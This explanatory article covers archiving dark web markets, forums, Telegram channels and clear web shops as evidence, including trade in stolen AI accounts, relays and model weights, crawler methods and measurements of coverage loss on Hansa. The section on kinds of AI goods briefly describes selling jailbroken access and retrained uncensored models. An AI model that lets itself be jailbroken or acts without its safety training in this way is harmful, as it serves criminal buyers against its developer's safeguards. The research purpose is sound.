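# Archiving dark web forums and marketplaces as evidence of trade in AI model access and stolen model weights

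## Dark web markets, AI model access and three uses of evidence

Dark web markets are online shops for illegal goods that customers can reach only through an anonymity network, usually Tor. *Drugs and the darknet* (2017), a joint study by the European Union's drug monitoring centre (EMCDDA) and its police agency (Europol), estimated that drugs made up about two thirds of all offers, with fraud and counterfeit goods the largest part of the rest. Researchers and police have copied such sites since 2011 because the pages usually vanish when the site does.

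Sellers now use the same dark web forums and marketplaces, along with messaging apps and ordinary websites, to offer stolen chatbot accounts, cheap access to expensive models, and chatbots without safety restrictions. Stolen weights from closed models could be traded in the same way. How far the methods developed for drug markets apply to these goods is an open question. Researchers can archive the listings as before, but much of what they learned to infer from drug markets depended on physical parcels, mandatory buyer reviews, and laboratory tests of what arrived.

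### Hidden services, markets and forums

A hidden service is a website that visitors can reach only through an anonymity network such as Tor, at an address ending in .onion. Tor passes traffic through a chain of volunteer-run computers so that no computer in the chain can identify both ends. According to the Tor Project, which maintains the software, the site first picks a few computers in the network as introduction points, connects to them through Tor and publishes a signed list of them. A visitor who has the address fetches the list, checks the signature and proposes a meeting point elsewhere in the network, where the two exchange data without revealing their locations to each other. The address is a cryptographic key, and only someone with the matching private key can run a site there. A returning visitor can therefore be sure of reaching the same site, but cannot find out who runs it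 or where its server is.

Onion services also have lawful uses. Tor Project's *Understanding .onion addresses and how onion services work* mentions SecureDrop, which journalists use to receive material from sources, and more secure access to Facebook. The ordinary web, which any browser can open, is called the clear web.

A market is a site with listings, vendor pages, reviews and usually escrow. Silk Road, which opened in early 2011, set the pattern, and *Traveling the Silk Road* (Christin, 2012) describes a purchase there step by step. The buyer paid in bitcoin, Silk Road held the money in escrow, and the seller shipped the goods. When the parcel arrived, the buyer "finalised" the order, which released the money to the seller, and left a rating from 1 to 5 with a comment. If the buyer forgot, the site finalised the order automatically after a set time. Established sellers could ask buyers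 to finalise before delivery, which moved the risk onto the buyer. Some later markets offered a safer arrangement in which two of the three parties (buyer, seller and market) had to sign before the money moved.

Because feedback was mandatory on Silk Road, Christin used it as a stand-in for sales and estimated that the site's sellers took in slightly more than $1.2 million a month. The estimate left out "stealth" listings, which no other page on the site linked to and which sellers often made for particular customers.

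A forum is a discussion site where sellers advertise in threads and usually close the deal in private messages, so the public page records an offer and seldom a sale. Some are closed-access forums, which admit members only by invitation, vetting or a fee. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes forums as places where newcomers learn the trade, groups recruit, and users regroup after a market has closed. Many forums are not on the dark web. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages that includes both clear web forums and forums behind Tor. Europol also finds that the line between the two is blurring as encrypted messaging apps connect them.

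### Why the sites disappear, and how copying began

EMCDDA and Europol examined why 89 markets closed. The most common reason, in 31 cases, was an exit scam, in which the operators shut the site without notice and keep the money in escrow. Another 24 closed voluntarily, with no known losses to users. Police closed 14, and 11 closed after they were hacked or their supposedly anonymous sites were unmasked. The researchers could not tell whether two closures were scams or hacks, and they found no reason for the other seven.

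The markets in that study had been active for eight and a half months on average, and 14 of them were still open at the time. *Drug supply>>Dark Web*, a page by the United Nations drugs office (UNODC), gives an average lifespan of one year and four months for markets from 2010 to 2023. According to Europol, lifespans have since shortened again, and administrators increasingly plan their shutdowns in advance, with coordinated deletion of data.

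An exit scam and a covert police seizure can look much the same from outside. Abacus, the largest market for Western customers in its last years, stopped operating in July 2025, after users began reporting trouble withdrawing money in late June. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, judged an exit scam the likely explanation in *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam*, but allowed that police might have seized the site covertly. The difference matters to anyone who wants the records later, because police may hold the servers after a seizure.

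Christin copied Silk Road between November 2011 and July 2012. Systematic copying of dark web markets and forums more broadly began after the FBI seized the site in October 2013. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen concluded that nobody could count on any successor to last as long, and was already seeing the press spread myths about Silk Road, such as the claim that it had sold the services of hitmen. From December 2013, Branwen copied the new markets every week and sometimes every day. Branwen, Christin, Décary-Hétu and colleagues released the collection in 2015 as *Darknet Market Archives (2013–2015)*. It covers some 89 markets and more than 37 forums, totals about 1.6 terabytes, and comes with the caution that such a copy is at best "a lower bound on how much was there".

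### Four kinds of AI goods

Most of the AI trade concerns model access, the ability to send requests to an AI model through an account, a key or a reseller. When a customer signs in to a chatbot, the service issues a session token, a string of characters that the browser sends with each later request. Software uses an API key for the same purpose. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service identifies the account from the token or key, checks the account's limits, runs the model and charges the usage to the account. Anyone who has the token or key can therefore spend the account holder's money or allowance.

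A buyer of stolen or farmed access receives a login, a session token or an API key. Thieves collect these with infostealers, malicious programs that copy what a browser has stored. In *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert*, an article on research by the identity company Okta, Chavanne (2026) explains that a stolen session token gets its holder past the password and the second login step. To farm access, a seller opens fake accounts in bulk and collects the free credit that AI and cloud companies give to new customers.

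Some sellers instead run a relay, a server that passes buyers' requests to AI companies through a pool of accounts or keys. The buyer receives only a key to the relay and can't see what lies behind it. The pool may consist of stolen keys, farmed trials, or subscriptions that the operator pays for and resells against the provider's rules. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, traces part of the demand to researchers in countries where AI companies restrict their services. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, reports on a network that illegally sells access to American models in China.

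Jailbroken access is model access sold with a method for making the model answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The buyer gets either the method or a login to a site where someone has already applied it. Such a site is often a wrapper, a service that presents another company's model, or a freely available one, as its own product. Hughes and colleagues report that the apparent developers of one much-publicised criminal chatbot conceded that anyone could do as well with a jailbroken ChatGPT or with GPT-J 6B, the public model they had used to build the chatbot.

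The two remaining kinds of goods involve model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the files and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer's involvement. Some developers publish their weights, and other people retrain these open-weight models so that they no longer refuse requests. Buyers of these uncensored models receive the files or an application that runs on them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 32 listings on three underground forums that referred to such models. Most promoted finished applications, and in the rest users explained how to build one. Because the original files are public, these listings don't indicate theft.

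Someone who buys the stolen weights of a closed model receives the model itself, whereas the company's own customers buy only access. *SoK* (2025), a survey of watermarks for language models, notes that a customer who uses a model through an API may be unable to see its weights. The developer cannot disable a copied file, though it can close a stolen account in minutes.

An advertisement's wording often leaves it unclear what kind of access is for sale. "Unrestricted AI, lifetime access" could describe a wrapper around a public model, a jailbreak that runs on a stolen API key, or a product that doesn't exist.

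### Three uses of an archive

People use copies of these sites to measure a trade over time, to warn someone, and to prove a fact in court. A copy that works for one purpose may be useless for another.

Measurement depends above all on collecting data the same way every time. *Trends in the availability and types of drugs sold on the internet*, by Man, Sutherland and colleagues at UNSW Sydney (2026), continues a series of crawls (automated passes that save a site's pages) that began in January 2014. Such a series can include fake listings and still show trends, as long as the share of fakes stays roughly steady. Changing the set of markets distorts the trends more. The number of drug listings in the team's snapshots rose from 26,462 in June 2025 to 55,785 in May 2026, but the team had added seven markets in the meantime, and the growth they estimated, 2.8 per cent a month, was not statistically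 significant. They also caution that listings only roughly indicate availability and do not measure sales.

A warning must come early and give enough detail to act on, but it can sometimes be wrong. EMCDDA and Europol wanted market data to feed into drug early-warning systems, which may otherwise detect a new habit only after it has taken hold. In the AI trade, the person to warn is often a customer whose key has leaked. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, reports that sellers turned stolen keys into cheap unlimited subscriptions while the victim received a bill for almost $1 million. A few hours' notice could have saved that customer a lot of money. Other warnings are for a wider public. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, relays a finding by the security company Bitsight that criminal forums offer an automated hacking tool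 that runs on stolen AI keys.

In court, a prosecutor has to show that a saved page matches what the site displayed on a particular date, that nobody has altered it since, and that the defendant operated the vendor's account. To support the claim that the page is unaltered, investigators use a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file changes, and a chain of custody, the record of who held the evidence and what they did to it. Published research is a poor substitute for this evidence. Hughes and colleagues alter every quotation, leave the forums unnamed and say that they are not trying to find out whether anyone committed a crime. Those choices protect forum members who never agreed to take part and do little harm to a study of attitudes, but they remove nearly everything a prosecutor would want to quote.

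### An invented advertisement

Suppose that a crawl of a market saves this listing, which is made up but typical:

> Premium AI access, all major models. 80% below official price. Works in every country. Account banned? Free replacement within 24 hours, 30-day guarantee. Escrow accepted. Vendor rating 4.8 (212 reviews).

Its terms are realistic. Chavanne reports that Okta saw discounts of 70 to 90 per cent. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that some sellers replace banned accounts for free. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026) relayed his comment in *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%*.

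Measuring the trade requires copies of the same listing from at least two dates. If the listing has 212 reviews in one crawl and 240 in the next, and the market requires buyers to leave a review, as Silk Road did, about 28 orders went through in between. On a drug market, that figure would also help estimate the quantity sold, because each order is a parcel of a stated weight. With model access, however, the 28 orders might correspond to a single theft or to a hundred, because one stolen key behind a relay can serve dozens of buyers, and one buyer with a guarantee can use up several accounts in a month.

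As a warning, the listing gives little information. It offers "all major models" without naming a company, and it contains no fragment of a key or account name that would let a provider find the leak. A security team would want to know whose models the seller can reach and how. If the seller uses customers' stolen keys, someone will soon receive a large bill, but if the seller uses farmed trial accounts, the provider bears the loss and no customer needs to be contacted. The team would also want the listing within hours, since a provider may already have cancelled the keys behind an old one. Even a vague warning has some value, though, because replacing a key that turns out to be safe takes little effort.

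In court, the listing would show at most that someone offered something. The same wording could come from someone selling stolen keys or trial accounts created in bulk, a paying subscriber reselling access against the rules, or a swindler who delivers nothing. Investigators would need other evidence to tell which. They might make a test purchase to find out what the product is, or use the market's database of users, orders and payments if police have seized it or someone has leaked it. The AI company might also find matching activity in its logs.

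A test purchase of drugs can establish what the product is. EMCDDA and Europol cite laboratory tests on cocaine that sellers had advertised as more than 95 per cent pure; the samples were 33 and 30 per cent pure. If a buyer tests "premium AI access" by typing a question, a fluent reply alone does not show which model wrote it or whose account was charged for it.

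## How researchers copy a hidden site

Researchers copy a hidden site with a crawler, a program that saves a page and then follows its links to other pages. Branwen made most of the copies in *Darknet Market Archives (2013–2015)* with wget, a free tool for downloading websites. The archive holds up to 4,438 dated copies and about 43.6 million files. Branwen logged more than 200 hours of work on it, much of it spent keeping the crawler running by solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out), restarting crawls and working around the sites' defences.

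### Finding the site and registering

Ordinary search engines do not index hidden services, and the addresses of these services change often. Branwen usually learned of a new market from Reddit or from The Hub, a dark web forum. In *Snorkeling in dark waters*, Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela, Pastrana Portillo and Suarez-Tangil (2025) automated the search. They took the most distinctive words from titles in criminal forums, entered them into three search engines for Tor sites, and used a crawler to follow links between sites. Hidden services often go offline for a while, so the crawler tried each address up to five times. It collected pages from more than 25,000 sites, but about 82 per cent of the front pages were copies or near-copies of others.

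Duplicates on that scale can badly inflate a count of sellers, because an AI reseller with ten addresses would look like ten resellers. The same market may run at many addresses, sometimes in another language or with prices in another currency. The team found exact copies by comparing the pages' hashes. For the rest, they used "fuzzy" hashes, which score how similar two pages are, and treated a score above 90 per cent as a match.

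Most markets and many forums show little to unregistered visitors. Whether a researcher may lawfully register under a false name depends on the country. Branwen opened a new account on each market with a unique, strong password. If someone later leaked a supposed copy of a market's user database, Branwen could test whether it was genuine by looking for that account.

Copying a large site through one account is often too slow. Yannikos, Heeger and Steinebach (2023), in *Scraping and Analyzing Data of a Large Darknet Marketplace*, opened 20 accounts on White House Market, which closed in October 2021, and ran several crawling programs in parallel. The market showed one CAPTCHA at the entrance and another after every ten pages. The team trained an image classifier for the entrance CAPTCHA, which solved 78 per cent of test puzzles, and wrote a puzzle solver for the other, which solved 83 per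 cent. This was enough to copy the whole market nine times.

### From login to dated copy

The researcher logs in by hand and saves the session cookie, a small file that identifies the logged-in session. The crawler sends this cookie with every request. Some markets also recorded which browser had logged in and refused requests from any other, so Branwen set the crawler, wget, to identify itself as that browser.

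The researcher next lists the links that the crawler must not open, because a crawler follows every link it finds and would soon log itself out. Branwen's list covered links for logging out, placing an order, sending a message, reporting a vendor and changing settings. It also covered redundant pages, such as the same category sorted in 15 different ways. The exclusion option in wget did not stop the crawler from opening these links, because wget opened each one first and deleted the saved page afterwards. Branwen therefore sent all requests through a separate filtering program, which blocked requests for the listed links before they reached the site.

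Branwen had learned that a crawler needs a list of links to skip while copying the Silk Road forum, which stayed online for some months after the FBI seized the market. Branwen's account had access to the Vendor Roundtable, a private section for sellers. The forum's software let members give up their access to a section by opening an ordinary link. Web standards say that opening a link should only fetch a page, and Branwen did not know that this software broke that rule. The crawler followed the link and lost its access, so it copied only part of the Roundtable. Meanwhile, another archivist had copied the forum from a regular account. Branwen estimates that the two copies together hold perhaps three quarters of what was left after members began deleting and censoring their old posts. Branwen later found that crawling a forum with that software efficiently required excluding at least 39 links.

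Pages load slowly through Tor and many requests fail, so the crawler has to wait and retry. A failed request produces an error, but an expired login may not, because some markets answer every later request with the login page, which the crawler keeps saving. Branwen limited this problem by configuring wget not to follow repeated redirections, but that did not help when a market put the login form inside the requested page, as apparently happened in some crawls of Black Bank Market. Someone has to search the saved text for login forms to catch such cases.

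The crawler should also log every response and error, and the log should be stored with the pages. Without it, nobody can tell later whether a category was empty or the crawler never reached it. Branwen's example is Diana Dolliver's *Evaluating drug trafficking on the Tor Network* (2015), which found that drugs made up only 1 to 2 per cent of sales on Silk Road 2. Branwen calls that result nonsense and blames a grossly incomplete copy of the site. The crawler may have been stuck in the e-book section when the site went down, but this is a guess, because Dolliver's crawls have no error log.

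Branwen named each crawl's folder after the day the crawl ended. A page in the folder can be several days older than that date, which is precise enough for a weekly trend but may not be for a court. Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela and colleagues avoid the problem by storing a time with each page. According to Wilson, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Collecting Public Domain Data for Tracking Cybercrime and Online Extremism*, many sites do not state the time zone of the times they display, and some convert them to the visitor's own, so the collector has to work out the zone before starting. They also advise keeping the raw page as well as the extracted data, so that the researcher can redo a faulty extraction even after the site has gone.

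The last step is to compare the copy's size with that of earlier copies. In Branwen's experience a market seldom grows or shrinks by more than 10 per cent in a week, and a copy of a forum should only grow. A crawl of a large market that finishes within a few hours has almost certainly failed. The White House Market crawls fit this rule. They recorded between 42,829 and 47,779 listings from 26 August to 7 October 2021, and the largest fall between two crawls was about 4 per cent in ten days, in the month the market closed. Comparing sizes will reveal a crawl that stopped early, but not a section that every crawl has missed.

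The method failed completely on some sites. Blue Sky Market rejected every request from wget, although the same pages opened normally in a browser, and Branwen never found out why. Another market, Middle Earth, limited how many pages a user could open in one session.

### Sixty-seven hours for one pass

Cuevas, Miedema and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement by Proxy*, crawled Hansa, a market that Dutch police secretly ran for a month before closing it in July 2017. They made about 12 requests a minute, a pace meant to avoid both alerting the operators and overloading the site. Their data up to 7 July 2017 contain 48,330 listings. If each listing has one page, a full pass at that pace takes

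48,330 ÷ 12 ≈ 4,028 minutes ≈ 67 hours,

or nearly three days. Category pages, vendor profiles and repeated requests would add to this. The team's actual sessions lasted from a few minutes to a few days, and 3 of their 17 crawls failed because the login cookies had stopped working.

The site keeps changing during those 67 hours. If the operators ban a vendor on the second day, the vendor's profile, listings and reviews vanish, and the copy contains only the pages the crawler had already saved. Two listings in the same copy may never have been online at the same time. None of the nine crawls of White House Market found more than 47,779 listings, but together they found 57,007 different ones. Each crawl therefore lacked at least 9,228 of them, about one in six, either because they were not online at the time or because the crawler missed them.

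Slow crawling is a bigger problem for tracking sales of AI accounts than sales of drugs. A drug vendor can leave the same listing up for months, whereas someone selling a batch of stolen accounts may remove the offer once the batch sells or the provider cancels the accounts. If a crawler runs continuously and returns to each part of the site every 67 hours, an offer that stays up for 24 hours has about a 36 per cent chance (24 in 67) of being online when the crawler visits.

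A researcher interested only in AI goods can crawl just those listings and copy them more often. If a market has 500 of them, one pass at five seconds per listing takes about 42 minutes, so the crawler could return several times a day. However, the copy won't show how large the AI trade is relative to the rest of the market, and it will miss any AI listings that sellers have filed under an unexpected category.

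### Forums that ban crawlers

A researcher banned from an open market can usually register another account, but an account on a closed-access forum may be irreplaceable. Campobasso and Allodi (2022), in *THREAT/crawl*, point out that a ban can destroy a credible identity that took months or years to build, and that paying the entrance fee again gives criminals more money. Crawlers for such forums therefore work more slowly so that they pass for human readers.

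CrimeBot is the crawler that collects forum posts for CrimeBB, a dataset that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre licenses to academics. In *CrimeBB* (2018), Pastrana, Thomas and colleagues explain how it works. A person registers, solves any CAPTCHA and logs in. The program then stores the cookie and keeps using the same browser identification and connection. It can restrict crawling to plausible waking hours in the place its connection appears to come from, and cap the time it spends each day and the number of pages it visits per crawl. It waits longer after a page with more text, as a reader would.

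On its first pass, CrimeBot copies everything. On later visits it starts with the newest posts in a thread and works backwards until it reaches one it already has, which saves many requests. In nine months the team collected more than 48 million posts from four sites. For the largest, Hackforums, the copy held between 96 and 99.8 per cent of what the forum's own counters showed, depending on the category. According to Wilson and colleagues, the collection, called CrimeBB, had grown by 2022 to more than 99 million posts from 34 forums in five languages.

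Sellers on forums usually put their terms in the first post of a thread. A crawler that works backwards and stops at the first reply it has already saved will not notice if a seller later edits that post to change the price or guarantee. Crawlers also cannot recover material removed before their first visit. Hackforums removed its section for "booter" services, which knock websites offline for a fee, before CrimeBot's first crawl. Pastrana and colleagues could restore only part of it, from a copy that other researchers had made.

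*CARONTE* (Campobasso, 2020) describes a tool meant to save researchers from writing a new program for each forum's layout. The tool learns a forum's structure with some human help while keeping a low profile. Campobasso tried it on four forums and compared its traffic, as the forum's server would see it, with that of standard crawlers and human users. Campobasso and Allodi developed the idea further in THREAT/crawl, which they tested on seven forums. The user opens a sample of each type of page and clicks on the parts that matter, such as the thread title, the author and the button for the next page. The program then works out how to find the same parts on other pages. Some forums randomise the internal names of page elements to prevent this, so the program has four fallback methods to try before it prompts the user for help.

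A crawler can also be made harder to detect by having it open pages in random order, pause for irregular periods and visit pages of no interest. Wilson and colleagues recommend all three, along with a limit of a few requests an hour. All of these measures lengthen the crawl, so making a crawler harder to detect also makes its copy more out of date by the time it is finished.

The XIN dataset took just over five years to collect, from the first request on 20 July 2020 to the last on 27 August 2025. Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2026), in *Crime VIP*, copied a closed-access forum, mostly in Russian, whose real name they withhold. They had only one account, supplied by an industry partner, so they could not run crawlers in parallel. Reading decade-old threads one after another might also have given them away. More than once, so many new posts had appeared by the end of a complete pass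 that they had to start again. The dataset contains 1,304,542 posts in 200,889 threads, dating back to February 2005. They collected about 700 posts per day of crawling, while the Hansa crawler made 720 requests in an hour.

Even after five years, the copy has gaps. The team's account could not open one section, which admits only members whom others have vouched for and voted in. Some posts elsewhere are hidden from anyone who has not posted enough, and the team could not read them because its ethics rules forbade taking part. These hidden posts make up only about 0.5 per cent of the dataset, but they could still include a large share of the serious offers.

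The team also saved only text. Many researchers do the same, because a crawler that downloads images from criminal sites may collect child abuse material, which is illegal to possess in many countries. In XIN, 40,341 posts have a marker with the image's address in place of the picture. If a seller of AI access posted a screenshot of a working account as proof, the dataset would record that the post had an image but not what it showed.

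### Telegram and Discord

Telegram is a messaging app with channels, where only administrators post, and groups, where members talk to each other. It seems easier to copy than a hidden site because its official interface lets programs download a chat's whole history. *TeraGram* (2026) describes a collection of 5.95 billion messages, dating back to September 2015, that was gathered from May to November 2025.

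The chat history that Telegram returns includes only messages that nobody has deleted. *A Data-Driven Analysis of the Sovereign Citizens Movement on Telegram* (2024), based on more than 888,000 messages, notes that its collector could not retrieve anything deleted before collection began. The *TeraGram* team downloaded each chat once, so it has only the messages that had survived until that day. A seller who deletes each offer once the accounts sell out would leave a channel that looks almost unused. Buyers and sellers usually settle the deal in a private conversation, where Telegram lets either of them delete the messages for both. If one of them does, a screenshot may be the only record of the sale.

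Whole Telegram channels also disappear. While researchers were collecting messages for the *Brazilian Social Media Anti-vaccine Information Disorder Dataset* (2026), some channels closed, changed their names or went private. Brazil's Supreme Court had messages and entire channels removed. The researchers tracked renamed channels by their internal ID numbers, which anyone gathering evidence would also need to record. Telegram also made them wait between requests, for anywhere from seconds to hours. A message in a private group has no address that an outsider can open, so an outsider's crawler cannot return to it as it can to a market listing.

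The channels are also hard to find. *TeleScope* (2025) describes a common method, which starts from a list of known channels, looks for messages forwarded from other channels, and then repeats the search in those. The team saved descriptive data on every channel it found but downloaded messages only from the public ones, up to October 2024. The method cannot find a channel whose messages nobody forwards, and it would miss a seller who sends invitation links only to buyers.

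*The Pushshift Telegram Dataset* (2020) notes that some channels can be read only after joining. A collector who joins appears among the members and faces much the same choices as on a closed-access forum. This problem is more common on Discord, a chat service divided into communities called servers, because people usually enter a server through an invitation link. *Researching the Evolving Online Ecosystem* (2023), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and the company CASM Technology, used Telegram and Discord as test cases for the technical, ethical and legal barriers to such research.

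Collectors can cope with some of this by working continuously and relying on informants. In *A tight scrape*, Turk, Pastrana and Collier describe collecting about 300 Discord and Telegram channels alongside 26 forums. Wilson and colleagues advise capturing short-lived channels in real time. The Cambridge centre relied on outside experts who were already watching extremist Islamist channels to find them. The experts sent in new channels, and the centre told them when old ones closed. A similar arrangement could work for AI accounts, since security staff at AI companies and resellers' unhappy customers come across channels that no automated search would find.

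Large files are another weak point. The *TeraGram* collection keeps captions and descriptive data for images and videos but not the files themselves, and the Brazilian team skipped any file of 50 megabytes or more. The weights of a large language model take up many gigabytes. If someone posted stolen weights in a channel, collectors with these rules would save the announcement but not the files, which are the best means of checking whether the announcement was true.

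### Shops on the clear web

An ordinary website loads quickly and needs no Tor connection, but its defences can be harder to get past than those of a dark web market. Market operators avoid outside companies that could identify them, and many tell their users to switch off JavaScript, which web pages use to run small programs. Yannikos and colleagues note that these operators have to build their own CAPTCHAs, which are usually easier for a program to solve than professional ones. A shop on the clear web can hire a protection company such as Cloudflare, whose service tests whether a visitor is using a real browser and can trap a crawler in an endless series of CAPTCHAs. Wilson and colleagues mention that researchers can explain their work to the protection company and ask it to let the crawler through, an option that does not exist on the dark web.

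A shop selling AI accounts also depends on other companies for its web hosting, domain name and payment service, and could suddenly lose any of them. In an example from the same chapter, the social network Parler lost its hosting and its place in Apple's and Google's app stores in January 2021, and its users moved to other platforms. An investigator should save a shop's pages before reporting it to its host, because a successful complaint removes them.

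## How much of a market a copy misses

A crawl's log records failed requests but not pages the crawler never discovered. Counting those pages requires the operator's own records, which outsiders seldom see. In a Delft thesis, Stinenbosch (2019) noted that nobody had validated the usual ways of measuring dark web markets, and tested them on a market's confiscated database. Cuevas and colleagues then compared real crawls of the Hansa market with its operators' records of users, listings and orders. The Dutch police, who had seized Hansa, gave them supervised access to its back-end database.

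Much research depended on how complete these copies were. The team counted more than 60 papers since 2013 that had used data from such markets or their forums. Several of the best-known papers relied on a single crawl, and few described their crawling methods.

### Fourteen crawls of Hansa

Cuevas and colleagues separate two ways of losing information. The first, collection loss, covers anything that visitors could have seen but the crawls did not save. In plain notation, for any period:

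public = every listing, review and vendor that a visitor could have seen

saved = the part of "public" that the crawls captured

coverage = saved ÷ public

collection loss = 1 − coverage

The second, inference loss, arises when a researcher uses the saved pages to work out something that no public page showed. Sales are the usual example. If some buyers leave no review, then for any listing

number of reviews ≤ number of sales,

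and a researcher who counts reviews will undercount sales even with a perfect copy.

The team had 14 usable crawls from October 2015 to July 2017. For each crawl date, they matched the saved listings, reviews and active vendors to those in the database up to that day. The database lacked nearly half of the order records, but it held about 99 per cent of listings and reviews, so it was well suited to this comparison.

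| | Average coverage of one crawl | Coverage of all 14 crawls together |
|---|---|---|
| Listings | 57% | 51% |
| Reviews | 63% | 59% |
| Vendors | 75% | 74% |

Weighted by the number of items of each kind, the combined coverage of the 14 crawls was about 54 per cent, so they missed about 46 per cent of everything. Their combined coverage was lower than that of the average single crawl because most of them date from Hansa's first months, when there was little to copy. The team had no usable crawl between June 2016 and July 2017, while the number of listings in the database grew from 28,700 to 112,800. The last two crawls could not capture all the new listings, partly because sellers had already hidden or deleted some of them.

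Before they saw the database, Cuevas and colleagues had little reason to suspect so large a gap, because their counts mostly agreed with those of other researchers. In the summer of 2017 another group found 51,800 listings on Hansa, and Cuevas and colleagues had 48,330. Both totals are less than half of the number in the database, though some of the difference may be listings that were no longer visible. Agreement between two crawls may therefore mean only that both missed the same pages.

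### Which listings went missing

The Hansa crawls captured 61,248 listings and missed 61,885. Had they missed listings at random, the copy would still give a good estimate of the average price, but the two groups differed in every feature the team tested. The median price was $30 for captured listings and about $66 for missed ones. Captured listings had a median of 637 views, compared with 232 for missed ones, and on average more than twice as many reviews. Sellers or staff had hidden 5 per cent of the captured listings and 20 per cent of the missed ones, and the percentages for deleted listings were the same.

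The crawls were more likely to capture cheap, popular listings that stayed online, so a researcher working from this copy would underestimate the typical price and overestimate the typical number of reviews. Every captured review belonged to a captured listing, so when the crawler missed a listing, it usually missed the reviews on it too.

Coverage varied even more between product categories. The crawls captured about 77 per cent of listings for digital goods but only about 35 per cent of those for cannabis. The higher figure is encouraging for anyone studying AI accounts, which a market would normally file under digital goods, but the team did not explain the difference. If the crawls captured more digital listings because those stayed up for months, that advantage would not extend to a batch of stolen accounts that sells out in a day.

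*Darknet Market Archives (2013–2015)* describes another bias that affects ratings. Sellers banned for fraud are missing from later copies, and few of their victims revise an earlier good rating, so fraud looks rarer than it was.

### From reviews to revenue

Most estimates of a market's sales start from its reviews. *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015) describes the method in detail, using 1,908 crawls of 35 markets. Soska and Christin first removed duplicate reviews, because each new crawl of a listing saves its old reviews again. They then dated each review as closely as the site allowed, from within the hour to within the month. Finally, they valued each review at the price they had seen on that listing nearest to the review's date.

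The last step can go wrong because a seller who runs out of stock often raises the price to an absurd level instead of deleting the listing and losing its reviews. Such a "holding price" can exceed a million dollars, and mistaking one for a real price could ruin an estimate for the whole market. Soska and Christin dropped every price that was zero or above $10,000, and then any that was more than five times the listing's median price or less than a quarter of it.

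Counting listings is easier, but the count is a poor measure of sales. On Evolution, a large market that opened in 2014, average daily sales per listing fell from about $85 in early July to about $19 in September that year as new sellers arrived. A few listings there had each brought in more than $1 million.

For Hansa, Cuevas and colleagues could check the review method against the money that had changed hands. They estimated total revenue at $13.1 million from their crawls and $27.4 million from the database's full set of reviews, which a perfect copy would have contained. The payment and order records showed $50.1 million, nearly four times the estimate from the crawls. To find the sources of the shortfall, the team calculated revenue in five ways for March 2017, a month with complete order records.

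| Basis of the calculation | Revenue in March 2017 |
|---|---|
| Reviews in the crawls | $1,179,993 |
| All reviews in the database | $2,548,941 |
| All orders, counting one item each | $3,358,041 |
| All orders, counting every item | $3,711,904 |
| All orders, with shipping | $3,853,339 |

About half of the shortfall comes from missing pages, and most of the rest comes from sales without a review. Ignoring bulk orders and shipping contributes much less.

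The team had no usable crawl from that March. They recovered some of the month's reviews from the crawls of July 2017 only because Hansa kept old reviews on display. Dream Market, by contrast, deleted reviews after 150 days, and the Russian-language market Hydra did so after 240. Under Dream Market's rule, a July crawl would have captured no reviews from January.

### Crawling once, twice or thirty times

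The team had only Hansa's history to study, so they also simulated markets that grew and changed as Hansa had, and crawled them on different schedules. Median coverage was about 14 per cent for a single crawl at one page per second, and about 30 per cent for two crawls on different days. On the best possible days, coverage would have been 73 and 84 per cent respectively.

These medians are much lower than the 57 per cent of listings that an average real crawl captured, but the two figures are shares of different totals. The real crawls were compared only with what had existed by the day of the crawl. The simulated figure appears to be a share of everything the market ever held, so a crawl in a quiet early month captures little of it, however thorough the crawl is. This stricter measure applies to any study that describes a market's entire trade from one or two crawls.

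More crawls help, though each adds less than the one before. Raising coverage from 60 to 80 per cent took almost twice as many crawls. Spacing them evenly made little difference, although a market that often deletes pages probably needs a regular schedule. *Darknet Market Archives* made it possible to combine crawls in this way later. *A large-scale longitudinal structured dataset of the dark web cryptomarket Evolution (2014–2015)* (2023) merges 115 crawls of that market and 96 of its forum from the archive into a dataset of more than 80,000 listings and 500,000 posts.

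When a site limits the number of requests, a crawler can improve its coverage by choosing pages well. Cuevas and colleagues simulated a crawler that used three quarters of its requests to reread the listings with the most reviews and the rest to read pages it had not seen. It averaged 77 per cent coverage, against 67 per cent for a crawler that picked pages at random. When it used only a quarter of its requests for rereading, it did worse than the random crawler. The approach suits revenue estimates, because a few listings earn most of the money, but it is a poor way to look for something rare, such as the first advertisement for a stolen model.

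### Checks against trial evidence

Soska and Christin compared their own figures with three from criminal cases and a leak, since they had no seized database. At the trial of Ross Ulbricht, who ran Silk Road, prosecutors produced a ledger of the site's commissions. The ledger recorded $680,279 over the months that Christin had crawled the site, or about $1.2 million a year, compared with Christin's estimate of $1.1 million a year.

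The second figure comes from the criminal complaint against Blake Benthall, the administrator of Silk Road 2. In September 2014 Benthall told an undercover agent on the site's staff that monthly sales were about $6 million, and later said $8 million. That is roughly $200,000 to $250,000 a day, close to what Soska and Christin had calculated from reviews. The third figure comes from a leaked page from a seller's account on the market Agora, which showed sales of $3,460 on 5 June 2014. Soska and Christin had estimated $3,408 for that seller on that day.

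The Silk Road ledger is the best of the three checks, since it covers many months and Ulbricht kept it for private use. Benthall's figures were round numbers in a conversation, and the Agora page concerns one seller on one day. Still, the review-based estimates came far closer in all three cases than for Hansa. Silk Road, Silk Road 2 and Agora all required buyers to leave reviews, which removes most of the gap between reviews and orders. Soska and Christin also tried to crawl each market every two or three days for most of their study, whereas the Hansa team had gone 13 months without a usable crawl. Their results suggest that the review method can work well when reviews are mandatory and crawls are frequent, but it can fall far short without those conditions, as it did for Hansa.

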